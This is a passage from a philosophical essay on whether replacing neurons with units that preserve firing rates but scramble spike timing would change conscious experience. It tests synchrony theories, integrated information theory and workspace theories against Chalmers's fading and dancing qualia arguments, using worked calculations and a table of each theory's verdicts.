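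Crick and Koch did not say whether synchrony was part of consciousness or a means to it. Their two reasons for its greater effect imply that it is a means of driving other neurons, while the idea that it joins features into a percept comes closer to making it part of consciousness. In *A framework for consciousness* (2003), they gave up the view that synchronised firing is sufficient for consciousness. They suggested that it helps a coalition of neurons win a competition, after which the coalition may no longer need it.

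Wolf Singer and his colleagues developed the other main synchrony theory. In *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?*, Engel, Fries and colleagues (1999) proposed that millisecond-scale synchrony, whether or not it is rhythmic, may be one of the necessary conditions for awareness. Their main evidence was an experiment on binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different pattern and perception alternates between them. In the primary visual cortex of awake cats, neurons responding to the pattern the cat was following were well synchronised. Average activity did not distinguish the perceived pattern from the other one.

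The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle objected that synchrony might only be a sign of consciousness, or a remote cause like the brain's supply of glucose and oxygen. Engel and colleagues conceded that the experiment did not prove otherwise. They wrote that proof would require abolishing synchrony without disturbing any other feature of neural activity that matters to the computation, and they thought this very unlikely to happen soon in vertebrates.

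Rate-only units are poorly suited to this test because synchrony changes how strongly neurons drive their targets, so removing it usually disturbs the targets' rates too. Yoked units would keep the rates right, but only because they no longer respond to one another. A brain made of the cruder local units would come closest, since its parts would still interact and could fire at the usual rates, at least in familiar conditions. If awareness disappeared in such a brain, synchrony would have a role beyond driving other neurons. But the loss would be hard to detect, because the patient might well report everything as before. Engel and colleagues accept that neuroscience can identify conscious states only through behaviour, and suggest that "neural correlates of conscious behavior" may be the more accurate name for what they study.

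Singer later made the theory more specific in *The contribution of the neurosciences to theories of consciousness*. Synchrony is as much a part of ordinary neural processing as firing rates are, so its presence alone cannot distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. He proposes that conscious processing differs in how far synchrony extends across the brain and in how precise and stable it is. In one of his group's experiments, people looked at words that a mask sometimes made invisible. About 180 milliseconds after a word appeared, a brief burst of fast synchrony between the back, sides and front of the head distinguished seen words from unseen ones, while local synchrony was similar for both. A later study by other researchers, with electrodes inside the skull, also linked long-distance synchrony to seen words, but found it 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appeared.

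On this version, a surgeon could remove awareness without scrambling the relative timing of spikes within any one area. Suppose the replacement units in the visual cortex all delayed their spikes by the same amount, and that amount changed unpredictably several times a second. The units would still fire together, but their spikes would no longer have a stable timing relation to those in the frontal cortex.

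Scrambling each unit independently might affect Singer's measure less, because his electrodes pick up the summed activity of many neurons. If each spike at 40 Hz shifts randomly with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, pairs of neurons keep only about a fifth of their shared pattern. The summed rhythm keeps about 45 per cent of its size, and its peaks stay at the same moments because early and late spikes balance out. Two large regions could therefore remain in phase. We can't tell from the experiments with words whether awareness requires coordination between individual spikes or only between populations.

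Singer describes conscious experience as arising only when the brain binds widely distributed information into one coherent representation. In his account synchrony does the binding, so spike timing is closer to being part of consciousness itself than it is in Crick and Koch's later view. But he also explains the benefits of synchrony by its effects on receiving neurons, and he doesn't rule out another mechanism that could bind the same information.

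### The dynamic core

In *Consciousness and complexity*, Tononi and Edelman (1998) noted that each experience is unified and differs from an enormous number of others that the person could have had. They proposed that the neural basis of consciousness, which they called the dynamic core, must share both features. Under this hypothesis, as *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* summarises it, neurons contribute directly to experience only if they belong to a distributed cluster that becomes highly integrated within hundreds of milliseconds and has a very large repertoire of possible activity patterns.

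A functional cluster is a set of neurons that interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. To measure this, one can calculate the set's integration, the sum of its parts' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

I(X) = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(X)

This is zero if the parts are statistically independent. Dividing it by the mutual information between the set and the rest of the brain shows how distinct the set is. A related measure, neural complexity, captures the second requirement. According to *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, it is low when the parts are either completely independent or completely dependent on one another. It is high when small groups are fairly independent but the system as a whole is not.

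All these quantities depend on how finely one records the activity. Suppose an experimenter counts each neuron's spikes in successive 200-millisecond intervals, and a rate-only unit redraws its spikes within 50-millisecond windows. Each interval contains exactly four windows, so if the rates have not drifted, every count stays the same, and so do the integration, mutual information and complexity calculated from those counts. With 500-millisecond windows, spikes move between intervals and many of the dependencies weaken. Mutual information can then fall steeply. If the activity of two groups has a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation r, their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits, so halving the correlation from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces it from 0.32 bits to 0.07.

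If the experimenter counted spikes in 5-millisecond intervals instead, synchrony would be one of the dependencies, and a T of 50 milliseconds would remove much of it. The hypothesis favours the slower measurement because it concerns a process that unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds. But the cluster must become integrated within that time, and faster interactions may help integrate it. The most natural reading is that dependence over fractions of a second is a constituent of consciousness, while millisecond timing is at most a means of producing it.

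A brain of yoked units has the same firing rates as the intact brain, so it also has the same statistical dependencies at any timescale much longer than T, even though its units do not interact. In *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness*, an abstract published by the Swartz Foundation, Tononi attributes consciousness to interactions among groups of neurons. If he means this literally, the yoked brain has no dynamic core, even though the measures, calculated from its recorded activity, would indicate one.

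### Integrated information theory

Tononi's later work, integrated information theory, replaces statistical dependence with causal power. It asks what each part of a system would do to the others if someone put the system into each of its possible states. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, describe how to identify the conscious part of a brain:

1. Take a set of units in its current state, and calculate how strongly that state constrains the set's own previous and next states.
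2. Divide the set where the division makes the least difference. The cause-effect power that the division destroys is the set's integrated information, φ_s.
3. Compare all overlapping sets. The set with the highest φ_s is a complex, and on the theory only a complex is conscious.
4. Work out the causes and effects that every subset of its units has within the complex. The resulting structure determines what the experience is like.

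The comparison in the third step also covers different grains. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the units might be brain regions, neurons, molecules or something smaller, and they might update their states over minutes, milliseconds or microseconds. The correct grain is the one that gives the complex the most integrated information, and no other grain contributes to the experience. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives the example of minicolumns, which are groups of 100 to 1,000 neurons. If minicolumns are the units of the complex, single neurons cannot also be units.

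Behaviour has no role in this choice. Tononi and Boly accept that time constants, such as that of a neuron's membrane, are important for understanding how a brain works, but hold that they may be irrelevant to consciousness. The grain that explains a patient's behaviour could therefore be finer or coarser than the grain that determines the patient's experience.

A unit of the complex has only two states, and Tononi and Boly allow many different sequences of finer states to count as the same state. Suppose the units are neurons that update every 100 milliseconds, and their two states are "at least one spike" and "no spikes". Two neurons that each fire once per interval then have the same history whether their spikes are aligned or scrambled, so spike timing makes no difference to experience at that moment. But the two states could instead be "a tight burst" and "any other pattern", in which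 case a replacement that preserves only firing rate would often be in the wrong state.

Scrambling also affects the contest between grains. A single connection is enough to illustrate this, using the measure of intrinsic information in version 4.0 of the theory. If a unit's current state gives an effect the probability p, and the average probability over all its possible states is q, the information is

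p × log₂(p/q)

Suppose that an input spike makes a neuron fire in the next millisecond with a probability of 0.9, and that the neuron never fires without one. Then q is 0.45 and the connection carries 0.9 bits. Replace the neuron with a unit that fires just as often but at a random millisecond of the next 50. The probability for any particular millisecond falls to 0.018, q falls to 0.009, and the connection carries only 0.018 bits. If instead both are described in steps of 50 milliseconds, the unit's connection carries 0.9 bits again. Randomised timing destroys nearly all the causal power at the fine grain and none at the coarse one. (The full theory compares whole systems, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.)

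*Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) finds a similar dependence in a system of two unreliable AND gates. Whether the pair has more integrated information as two small units or as one larger unit depends on how unreliable the gates are. Replacing neurons with rate-only units could therefore change which grain has the most integrated information. If that grain is milliseconds in a healthy brain, the replacements would reduce integrated information there, and a coarser grain might then have the most, with a different causal structure and a different experience. The brain might also break up into several smaller complexes.

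If the right grain is already coarse, scrambling is less threatening, because weakening a finer grain would not make it the right one. The patient's experience would still change if the causal relations at the coarse grain changed. A cell that fires for 40 simultaneous spikes but not for 40 scattered ones responds differently after the replacement, even in a description that ignores spike times. Integrated information theory therefore also requires something like a closed level for the experience to stay the same. The units must have the same effects on one another as before, as well as the same states. Yoked units have no effects on one another, so their integrated information is zero.

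The theory requires more of a silicon unit than accurate spikes. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch considered a computer that simulated a human brain down to its synapses. They suspected that the computer would consist of many tiny complexes running at its clock speed, with nothing like a human experience. Tononi and Boly go further and say the theory can prove that present-day computers would not share our experiences even if they were functionally equivalent to us. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out that two systems can have the same transitions between whole-system states and still differ in causal structure.

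Those verdicts concern whole brains simulated on computers, but similar reasoning applies to a chip the size of a neuron. The chip must be more integrated than any combination of its own parts to count as a unit of the complex. A conventional processor running a model of the neuron would probably not qualify, even if it timed its spikes exactly. A chip with suitable physical circuits might qualify, because the theory does not rule out silicon as such. On this theory, a rate-only unit with the right circuits could preserve experience better than a timing-preserving unit with the wrong ones. Shanahan used a replacement argument against the theory's treatment of silicon in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

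Timing is thus a constituent of consciousness only if the states of the complex's units distinguish one spike time from another. The theory is unusual in offering a rule for deciding this, but nobody can yet apply the rule to a brain. Researchers have compared all possible grains only in small systems of two-state units. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, add that two grains might tie for the highest value, in which case the theory would need another principle to choose between them. They also object that if perfect functional equivalents of people could lack consciousness, it is hard to see what consciousness does for anyone or why it would have evolved. This objection applies to any theory on which scrambling could remove experience without changing behaviour.

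### Workspace and higher-order theories

According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network of connected neurons broadcasts it widely through the brain. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) describe the key event as ignition, when activity representing something crosses a threshold and neurons synchronise over large areas, particularly in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. They add that if computation is enough for consciousness, as the theory holds, a machine with a workspace could also be conscious, but they question that assumption with a replay thought experiment.

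Synchrony helps produce ignition, but on this theory consciousness depends on information becoming available throughout the network. Scrambled spikes might fail to push activity over the threshold for ignition, or ignition might occur normally but broadcast the wrong information. For example, if scrambling in the brainstem erased the difference in timing between signals from the two ears, the patient could hear a low tone vividly but not experience its direction. Since the theory treats timing only as a means of broadcasting information, a brain that preserved only firing rates would have the same experience if it still broadcast the same information to the same places.

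Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable representation of being in that state. *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon* lists this "meta-representation" as their main explanatory idea and the prefrontal cortex as its likely location. Here too, spike timing matters only if it contributes to the representation. Scrambling it makes no direct difference if the representation consists of a pattern of firing rates, but could change or abolish the experience if part of what is represented depends on timing.

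These theories do not specify how neurons must carry a representation, so they give no value of T at which experience would start to change. They also allow for intermediate cases. A rate-only brain, for example, might broadcast most of what the original did, but with less detail about sounds and textures. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) cites Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that functional similarity is a matter of degree and depends on how finely one describes the two systems.

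### Verdicts on three cases

On these theories, a change in behaviour is not always a sign of changed experience. If the surgeon scrambled spike timing only in the motor neurons, the patient would move and speak badly. But motor neurons lie outside the complex, the workspace and the prefrontal cortex, so experience would change only because the patient felt and heard the results.

The theories disagree most about rate-only units that leave behaviour unchanged. In practice, behaviour is most likely to stay unchanged when T is a few milliseconds, but most of the synchrony is then preserved too. A patient with a long T and unchanged behaviour would test the theories much better, but probably could not exist without further changes to the brain.

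In the table, "stated" marks a verdict that a theory's proponents give for this case or a very similar one. For workspace theory, the stated verdict comes from Gidon and colleagues instead. The other verdicts are inferences from the theories.

| Theory | Role of spike timing | Timing-preserving silicon | Rate-only units, behaviour changed | Rate-only units, behaviour unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
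| Synchrony theories | Part constituent, part means | Same experience (inferred) | With a long T, signals do not reach awareness (stated by Singer for poorly synchronised signals in early visual areas, inferred for a whole brain) | Reduced if synchrony is a constituent, possibly the same if it is a means (inferred) |
| Dynamic core | Constituent over fractions of a second, at most a means over milliseconds | Same experience (inferred) | Different if the slower dependencies are lost (inferred) | Same if the slower dependencies and interactions survive (inferred) |
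| Integrated information theory | Constituent only if it affects the states of the complex's units | Not like ours on conventional computers (stated for whole brains, inferred for single chips) | Different if causal structure changes at the winning grain (inferred) | Could still differ (stated for functional equivalents in general, inferred for these units) |
| Global workspace | Means | Same experience (stated that machines with a workspace could be conscious, inferred for this case) | Different if ignition fails or the broadcast information changes (inferred) | Same if the broadcast is the same (inferred) |
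| Higher-order theories | Means | Same experience (inferred) | Different if the relevant representations change (inferred) | Same if those representations survive (inferred) |

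## The fading qualia argument with rate-only units

Suppose the surgeon repeats Chalmers's series with the same patient at the same basketball game, but installs rate-only units with a rate window T of 50 milliseconds. Halfway through, half the patient's neurons have been replaced, and the other half receive many spikes with scrambled timing. Chalmers's argument applies to the patient at this stage only if the patient still behaves as before.

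### When behaviour changes

With a T of 50 milliseconds, the patient would very probably lose the ability to locate low sounds and would speak and move badly. The halfway patient would then not be a functional isomorph of the original person. Chalmers replied to Searle's paralysis case that organisational invariance "does not even come into play" without an isomorph, and the same reply applies to the rate-only patient.

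The reply defends the principle, but it also means nobody can use the principle to show that the patient's experience survived. The experience may be unchanged, reduced or gone.

If the experience did fade, function would decline along with it, as in falling asleep, so the case would not be strange in the way that Joe's is. Chalmers gives two further examples: the evolutionary chain from people back to trilobites, and a dog's poorer experience of colour, which goes with a poorer ability to tell colours apart. A patient who no longer heard low sounds as coming from a direction, and could no longer point to them, would be in much the same position as the dog.

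However, the loss of function has to match the loss of experience. Suppose only speech and sound localisation have suffered, and someone claims that the patient now sees the red uniforms as pale pink. The patient still sorts shades of red correctly and still calls the uniforms bright. This patient isn't an isomorph, but the claim is nearly as hard to believe as it was about Joe, since people who go deaf in one ear do not become wrong about colours. A version of the fading argument therefore survives the change in behaviour, but it needs the extra premise that the processes by which the patient forms beliefs about colour still work. Chalmers could take this for granted with an isomorph, but someone would have to check it with rate-only units, because scrambling might damage those processes and produce something like blindness denial.

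The same modified argument is needed from the first replacement. Replacing a single neuron with a rate-only unit probably shifts some behavioural disposition very slightly, so the patient is strictly no longer an isomorph. But a drop of a tenth of a percentage point on some task would hardly explain how a person could mistake pink for bright red.

### A physical measure of fading

In Chalmers's own series, every neuron and chip fires when the original neuron would have fired. Only the proportion of silicon changes, so recordings of spikes would show nothing fading. Rate-only units also reduce the coordination between neurons by a calculable amount.

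Let p be the fraction of neurons that the surgeon has replaced, and suppose that each unit scrambles its spikes independently, with a T long enough to destroy fine timing. A pair of neurons keeps its relative timing only if both are originals. A neuron picked at random is an original with probability 1 − p, so the share of pairs with intact relative timing is

(1 − p)²

This is an upper limit, because original neurons that receive scrambled input may also fire at new times. The table compares it with other quantities that someone might associate with experience. The column for groups of ten gives (1 − p)¹⁰, the share of such groups that contain no replacement. The column for the summed rhythm assumes that all the original neurons are equally locked to a 40 Hz rhythm. Units with a T of 50 milliseconds contribute nothing to that rhythm. In the last column, all the units delay their spikes by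 the same fixed amount instead of scrambling them independently.

| Fraction replaced, p | Pairs intact | Groups of ten intact | Size of summed 40 Hz rhythm | Pairs intact with one shared delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 35% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 3% | 70% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1% | almost none | 10% | 82% |

The order in which the surgeon replaces the neurons also matters. If the surgeon replaces them at random, about a quarter of the pairs within each brain area are intact at the halfway point. If the surgeon instead finishes one area before starting the next, half of the areas have all their internal timing at that point and the others have none. About 25 per cent of all pairs in the brain are intact in both cases, but the second order leaves about 50 per cent of the pairs within areas intact.

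Anyone who claims that Joe's experience fades in the silicon series has to link the fading to a property that doesn't affect any neuron's activity. In the rate-only series, a synchrony theorist can link it to something that an experimenter could measure with electrodes, which makes fading a more reasonable hypothesis than in the silicon series. But we can't determine from the measurements alone how vivid the patient's experience is, because different synchrony theories make different predictions. At the halfway point, a theory based on the summed rhythm would predict that half of the experience is lost, while a theory based on groups of ten would predict that nearly all of it is. If the replacements all have the same delay, a theory based on pairs would predict that experience fades and then comes back, since at the end of the series all the units have the right timing relative to one another.

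The calculation also bears on the possibility that experience disappears all at once. In a brain of a hundred billion neurons, the first replacement affects only one pair in 50 billion, and no later one affects more. Experience could still depend on synchrony in a way that involves a threshold. Mogensen discusses a model by Sebastián and Martínez (2024) in which the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

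dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

L stands for the number of active neurons, on some suitable scale. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the steady levels of vividness for each value of L. As L falls from 0 to −0.25, the highest steady level falls from 1 to about 0.71. Below L = −0.25, the only steady level is zero, so removing one more neuron at that threshold would eventually extinguish experience.

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation, and that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls. Chalmers had made a similar point about nonlinear systems in 1995. If L stands for the amount of synchrony, the second objection applies equally, but the first is weaker, because workspace theorists already believe, for independent reasons, that activity must cross a threshold before the brain broadcasts it. A sudden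 loss would then require no break in the laws of nature. But if the broadcast failed, the patient's reports would normally fail too, so behaviour would change.

### When behaviour stays the same: is there room for new beliefs?

A patient with a long T and unchanged behaviour is unlikely without further changes to the brain, but the surgeon might make them. For instance, the surgeon could leave the auditory pathways and motor neurons intact and install cruder local units elsewhere. These units respond only to the rates of their inputs, so they can keep firing at the usual rates.

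If rates form a closed level in this patient's brain and determine behavioural dispositions, the patient is an isomorph of the original person at the level of rates. Chalmers's argument then applies to the patient as it did to Joe, and its conclusion is that the patient's experience has not faded. Someone who thinks that timing matters to experience will reply that the patient's brain works differently inside, despite having the same rates and producing the same behaviour. This reply challenges a step of the argument that is secure in the silicon series.

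Chalmers uses this step to answer Searle's case of a patient who realises with horror that they are going blind but cannot say so. He argues that there is "no room in the system" for such new beliefs, because all the processing is the same as before.

Rate-only units change the brain's state at the level of spikes. If a neuron fires once in a 50-millisecond window and we locate the spike to within 2 milliseconds, the spike can fall in any of 25 positions, which is about 4.6 bits of information that the rate leaves out. Across a whole brain, an enormous number of spike-level states have identical rates. Some of these states could in principle correspond to a new belief.

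But a rate-only unit picks the position at random, so the position carries no information about what the patient sees or feels. The remaining original neurons are a better place to look, because their spike times depend partly on how closely their inputs coincide and so may contain a trace of the lost synchrony. If the trace changed how often these neurons fired, it could eventually affect what the patient said. But by hypothesis it does not change their firing rates, so it exists only in the timing, and nothing involved in speech uses it.

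Chalmers requires a belief to show up in some process in the system, though not necessarily in behaviour. The trace of lost synchrony is such a process, but it seems a poor candidate for the belief that one is going blind. That belief would normally frighten the patient, lead to other beliefs and make them want to leave the operating theatre. The trace has no such effects, because if it did, the patient would act differently in some circumstance. Searle's horrified patient therefore remains unlikely, but Chalmers can't use quite the same reason. He would have to argue that the changes in the brain don't function as a belief, which presupposes a functional account of belief. Searle could reject that account, but he would then have to explain why the trace amounts to the thought "I can't see" rather than some other thought or none.

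### A dilemma for the view that timing constitutes experience

Anyone who thinks that experience partly consists in spike timing has to say whether timing also affects what people judge and report about their experience. If it does, a rate-only patient will judge and report differently, so the patient is not an isomorph and Chalmers's argument does not count against their view. If it does not, the patient's experience can fade while their judgements stay the same, which is what Chalmers found so implausible about Joe.

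The evidence suggests that scrambling spike timing would affect judgement, at least in ordinary brains. Synchronous spikes drive other neurons more strongly than scattered spikes do, and the experiments on hearing and touch suggest that this affects behaviour. A synchrony theorist could therefore deny that a patient could in practice have a long T and unchanged behaviour.

This answer works only as long as nobody repairs the patient's behaviour without restoring the timing. Suppose volleys of spikes normally make certain cells fire fast, and the fast firing leads the patient to say "bright red". A surgeon could give those cells' replacements a rule that makes them fire fast without the volleys. If timing is only a means of producing experience, the repair may leave nothing missing. If timing is a constituent of experience, the patient's experience is still reduced, although their words and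 judgements are back to normal. So the theorist has only postponed the problem of unnoticed fading, unless every repair that restored the judgements would also have to restore the timing, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

The alternative is to accept that experience can fade unnoticed. A defender can say that the fading has a measurable cause in the brain, and that familiar cases of accurate introspection all involve brains with normal timing. They can also appeal to theories on which people regularly experience more than they can report. Mogensen's example is Victor Lamme's theory, on which activity that loops back and forth within the visual areas at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. This activity need not be available for report, so on this theory even a healthy person can have experiences that introspection misses.

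Chalmers could answer that missing some experiences is different from being wrong about all of them. On Lamme's theory, someone might fail to report part of what they see. But the halfway patient is asked directly about the uniform in the middle of their view, attends to it carefully and still gets its vividness badly wrong. This reply seems stronger than the objection, though how strong depends on how far the experience is supposed to have faded. A patient whose colours were only slightly weaker might easily fail to notice, particularly if the fading took months.

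An intermediate possibility is that timing might affect judgement, but less than it affects experience. Suppose vividness followed the share of intact pairs and had dropped to a quarter, while the patient's rating of the uniforms had dropped from nine out of ten to eight. The patient would not be an isomorph, but would still be badly wrong about the experience. To avoid this result, a theorist would have to say that judgement falls roughly in step with timing, which experiments could test.

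### Whether the patient is malfunctioning

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Block disputes Chalmers's claim that Joe's mind is working as well as the original person's. As Mogensen reports the objection, if Joe's experience has faded, his introspective processes are misfiring completely, which is naturally described as a pathology. Chalmers replies in effect that an isomorph of a healthy person must be healthy. Block objects that this assumes what is in dispute, that whether a system is working properly depends only on its functional organisation.

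In the silicon series, the only thing Block can say is wrong with Joe is the supposed mismatch between his experience and his reports. A rate-only patient has an abnormality that we can identify without mentioning experience, because half the units in the brain send spikes at the wrong times. A neurologist who recorded those spikes with suitable electrodes would call this a disorder.

A rate-only patient who failed to notice fading qualia would not necessarily have a disorder of judgement. Chalmers distinguishes Joe from people who deny their blindness by looking for strange inferences, confabulation or a psychiatric condition that biases thinking. A rate-only patient whose behaviour is unchanged would show none of these. Mogensen mentions Anton syndrome, in which people deny their blindness, as a real case of something like unnoticed loss of visual experience, and thinks Chalmers needs to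 explain why Joe's case is much harder to accept. Unlike people with Anton syndrome, the rate-only patient can still read the scoreboard and name the colours. The mistimed spikes therefore give Block's objection some support, but its defender would still need to show that they interfere with introspection.

### Whether the argument can rely on introspection

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel argues that the people Chalmers wants to convince have no reason to trust the halfway patient's reports. These people doubt that Robot is conscious even though it insists that it is, so they must already regard its reports as inaccurate, or as not being introspection at all. A system with one neuron left is almost exactly like Robot, so they should distrust its reports too. The original person's reports are trustworthy, but Chalmers's argument doesn't establish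 how far that trust should extend along the series toward Robot.

The two ends of the series are less alike with rate-only units. If experience depends on pairs of neurons with intact timing, half of it is gone once 29 per cent of the neurons have been replaced. If it depends on groups of ten, half is gone at about 7 per cent. Most of the supposed fading therefore happens near the original-brain end, where doubts about the patient's reports carried over from the fully replaced end are weakest, and this favours Chalmers. The units could also be made of living cells, in which case doubts about silicon would be no reason to dismiss the patient's reports.

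Schwitzgebel's further argument doesn't depend on position in the series. For simplicity, he imagines that introspection happens in one module, which queries other parts of the brain for an experience of red and produces a judgement from the signals they return. If silicon has replaced the visual areas, the module receives exactly the signals neurons would have sent. It would therefore produce the judgement that an experience of red was present whether or not there was one. Such an error would be unsurprising, because the engineers designed the silicon to send the same signals.

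With rate-only units, the module receives the same rates but different timing. It can detect the change if it responds to synchrony, in which case the patient's reports may change as well, but not if it responds only to rates. The experiments of Bagur and colleagues suggest that the auditory system converts timing into patterns of firing rates before the parts of the brain that make decisions use it, which makes the second possibility realistic. In a normal brain, a module that reads only rates could still track synchrony reliably, because certain rates would usually accompany synchronous firing. Rate-only units would break that connection, and introspection would become unreliable without any change in the module.

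Schwitzgebel's objection is therefore stronger in one respect when applied to rate-only units, because it explains why introspection works in healthy people and why it would fail in this patient. But if the module responds only to rates, the timing theorist cannot use people's reports of vivid experience as direct evidence that timing matters. The reports would be equally good evidence for a theory on which vividness depends on the rates themselves. Schwitzgebel does not reject Chalmers's conclusion. He thinks it unlikely that, among all the species with sophisticated behaviour that probably exist in the universe, humans happen to be among the few made of the right material for consciousness.

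### Vagueness and the loss of the overall pattern

Mogensen rejects the choice between sudden disappearance and fading. Suppose a vivid experience of the game is a particular large-scale pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as *brain* activity, because the word "brain" has no sharp boundary. In the middle of the series, there is therefore no fact about whether the patient is conscious. The patient doesn't have a pale or muffled experience either, because that would require a different pattern, so no one is determinately conscious and wrong about their experience.

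Mogensen compares this to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit. At some stage it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a statue of someone else.

The comparison fails if the parts change shape as well as material. Mogensen supports his view with evidence that conscious experience involves what the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls "a coherent brain-scale assembly", in which synchronised processing joins distant groups of neurons. Rate-only units remove this synchrony, so if synchrony is part of the overall pattern, the pattern does not stay the same. By the halfway point of the replacement, at least three-quarters of the pairs of neurons have lost their relative timing. A different and weaker pattern may have replaced the original, with a different and weaker experience, which is the fading Mogensen wanted to avoid.

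He could define the pattern by firing rates alone, so that it would stay the same as long as the rates did, but he would then have to give up the idea that synchrony is part of it. If the units were built from living cells, the patient would also clearly have a brain, so he could not rely on vagueness about what counts as a brain.

A better repair is to appeal instead to vagueness in how much synchrony an assembly needs to count as coherent, which is surely as vague as how many neurons a system needs to count as a brain. Mogensen could then say that, as synchrony falls, it becomes less and less true that the patient has the original experience. But he also needs it to be definite at every stage that the patient is having no other experience, and that depends on which neurons the surgeon replaces first.

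Suppose the surgeon begins with the visual areas. Mogensen considers the silicon version of this case and denies that the patient would be left with hearing and touch but no sight. He argues that parts of the pattern are conscious only as parts of the whole, and that the visual chips still contribute to the whole. In people blinded by damage to the visual cortex, by contrast, he holds that the remaining activity forms a complete pattern of its own that lacks visual information.

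If contributing to the whole requires synchrony, rate-only units in the visual areas would no longer contribute to it. The synchronised activity of the other areas would then resemble that of a person with cortical blindness, and on Mogensen's account the patient would definitely be conscious and definitely have no visual experience. If the patient still described the uniforms correctly and claimed to see them, Chalmers's argument would apply in full. Mogensen can avoid this conclusion only if visual information can belong to the whole through its effects on firing rates, without synchrony.

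Mogensen's second reply is for people who believe that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. They have to accept that experience disappears at some exact point in the series, but he argues that this need not be absurd. Suppose someone writes the same sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing less hard each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright until the sentence is too faint to exist at all. Similarly, whatever carries an experience might weaken while the experience continues to represent bright red. People normally learn what their experience is like by attending to what it represents, so the patient would have nothing to notice.

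This reply suits rate-only units rather well. Crick and Koch originally proposed that synchronised oscillations join features into one percept but carry no other information. Synchrony could then correspond to the pencil's pressure, and firing rates to the words. But because synchrony joins the features on this proposal, removing it might separate the red from the uniform and the shout from the player, which is more like mixing up the words than writing them faintly. That would change what the experience represents, and the patient ought to be able to notice.

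### Shanahan's case against integrated information theory

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan uses gradual replacement to argue against integrated information theory, which explicitly predicts that experience would fade unnoticed. The theory implies that a conventional computer simulating a brain would lack the brain's experience. To make the replacement series fit the theory, Shanahan has tiny robots send each neuron's signals to an outside computer, which also simulates the connections between neurons already moved there. Integrated information falls as the physical feedback loops disappear one by one.

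Shanahan imagines that Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, undergoes this process without knowing it. Twin Tononi, as he now is, still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. He then learns the truth from a scan. He can refuse to believe the scan, give up his claim to be conscious, or give up the view that a simulation can't be conscious. Shanahan expects him to choose the last. The real Tononi would have to say that his twin is wrong. Yet Shanahan argues that high integrated information plays no causal role in the real Tononi's certainty either, because nobody comes to believe that they are conscious by measuring it. The same sort of causal chain leads both of them to say the same words, so it is hard to see why only one of them should count as knowing that he is conscious.

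Unlike integrated information, synchrony can help cause a report in a healthy brain, by making cells fire that would otherwise have stayed silent. Someone who thinks that experience partly consists in synchrony can therefore say that the original person's claim to be conscious is caused by the thing it is about, while the rate-only patient's identical claim has another cause. Similarly, a working thermometer and one stuck at 20 degrees give the same reading in a 20-degree room, but only the working one is measuring the temperature. Shanahan's argument does not apply here because it relies on matching causal chains, and these two chains differ at the level of spikes. The patient still could not tell by introspection which kind of claim they were making.

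Shanahan also asks whether defenders of the theory would act on it. He imagines a switch that moves Tononi between his neurons and the simulation, and offers him $10,000 to be tortured while simulated, with the memory wiped before he returns. If the theory is right, nobody would suffer, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept. A surgeon could make the same offer to a synchrony theorist, with a switch that puts every unit into rate-only mode. A refusal would prove little in either case, because even someone 95 per cent confident in the theory would be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of torture.

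In the version without the wipe, Shanahan expects Tononi to return with a convincing memory of the pain and to complain about it. That prediction is less secure for the rate-only patient, because spike timing affects how synapses change and so may affect what the patient remembers. If the patient complained less than usual after returning, the scrambling would have changed their behaviour, but only after the return. If the surgeon had also arranged for learning to proceed normally, the patient would complain as much as anyone, and a synchrony theorist would have to say that the patient remembered a pain they had felt only faintly or not at all.

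## The dancing qualia argument with rate-only units

Chalmers's second argument can also be run with rate-only units. A surgeon gives a patient two circuits for the same patch of visual cortex, with a switch that selects which one drives the rest of the brain. One circuit consists of timing-preserving units, and the other consists of rate-only units that share a rate window T of 100 milliseconds. Both receive the same inputs throughout. Chalmers suggests that colour experience may depend largely on a small area of the visual cortex, so suppose the patch is that area and the patient is looking attentively at a red apple.

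In the original scenario, flipping the switch doesn't affect the rest of the brain because the two circuits send it identical signals, but a circuit of rate-only units sends spikes with different timing.

### What the rest of the brain receives

The fluctuation-driven cell from earlier has 1,000 inputs with a correlation of 0.01. If all of these inputs come from the patch, the cell fires about 49 times a second while the timing-preserving circuit drives the brain. After the flip, the inputs keep their rates but spread their spikes over 100 milliseconds. The variance of the cell's voltage falls from eleven times the uncorrelated value to about 2.8 times, and its firing rate falls to about 22 spikes a second. The change begins within about 10 milliseconds, the cell's membrane time constant. It would take much longer to detect from one cell's output, but a hundred such cells would together send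 about 49 spikes in 10 milliseconds before the flip and about 22 after it, once their voltages had settled. A strongly driven cell would change much less.

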